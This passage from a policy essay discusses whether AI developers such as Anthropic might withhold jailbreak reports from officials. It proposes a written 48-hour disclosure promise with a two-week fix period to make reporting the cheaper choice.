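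A developer's motives matter more when nobody can check what it reports. Officials can tell whether they received a model before its release, but they can't easily tell whether Anthropic left a jailbreak out of its reports. A company that fears a ban wants to look cooperative, and it can do so by sharing many minor flaws while withholding the one that might lead to one. Embedded evaluators could catch this if they can read internal incident reports, so the gap between METR's access at Anthropic and the narrower projects at OpenAI matters.

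Officials could also reduce the temptation not to report a jailbreak by promising in writing that a developer that reports one within 48 hours will get two weeks to fix it before any suspension, unless attackers are already using it. Some developers would use the two weeks to keep selling a dangerous product, so officials would need the power to demand temporary restrictions on the affected feature. But in the invented example, the promise would only need to cut the chance of suspension from 20% to below 15% to make reporting the cheaper choice.
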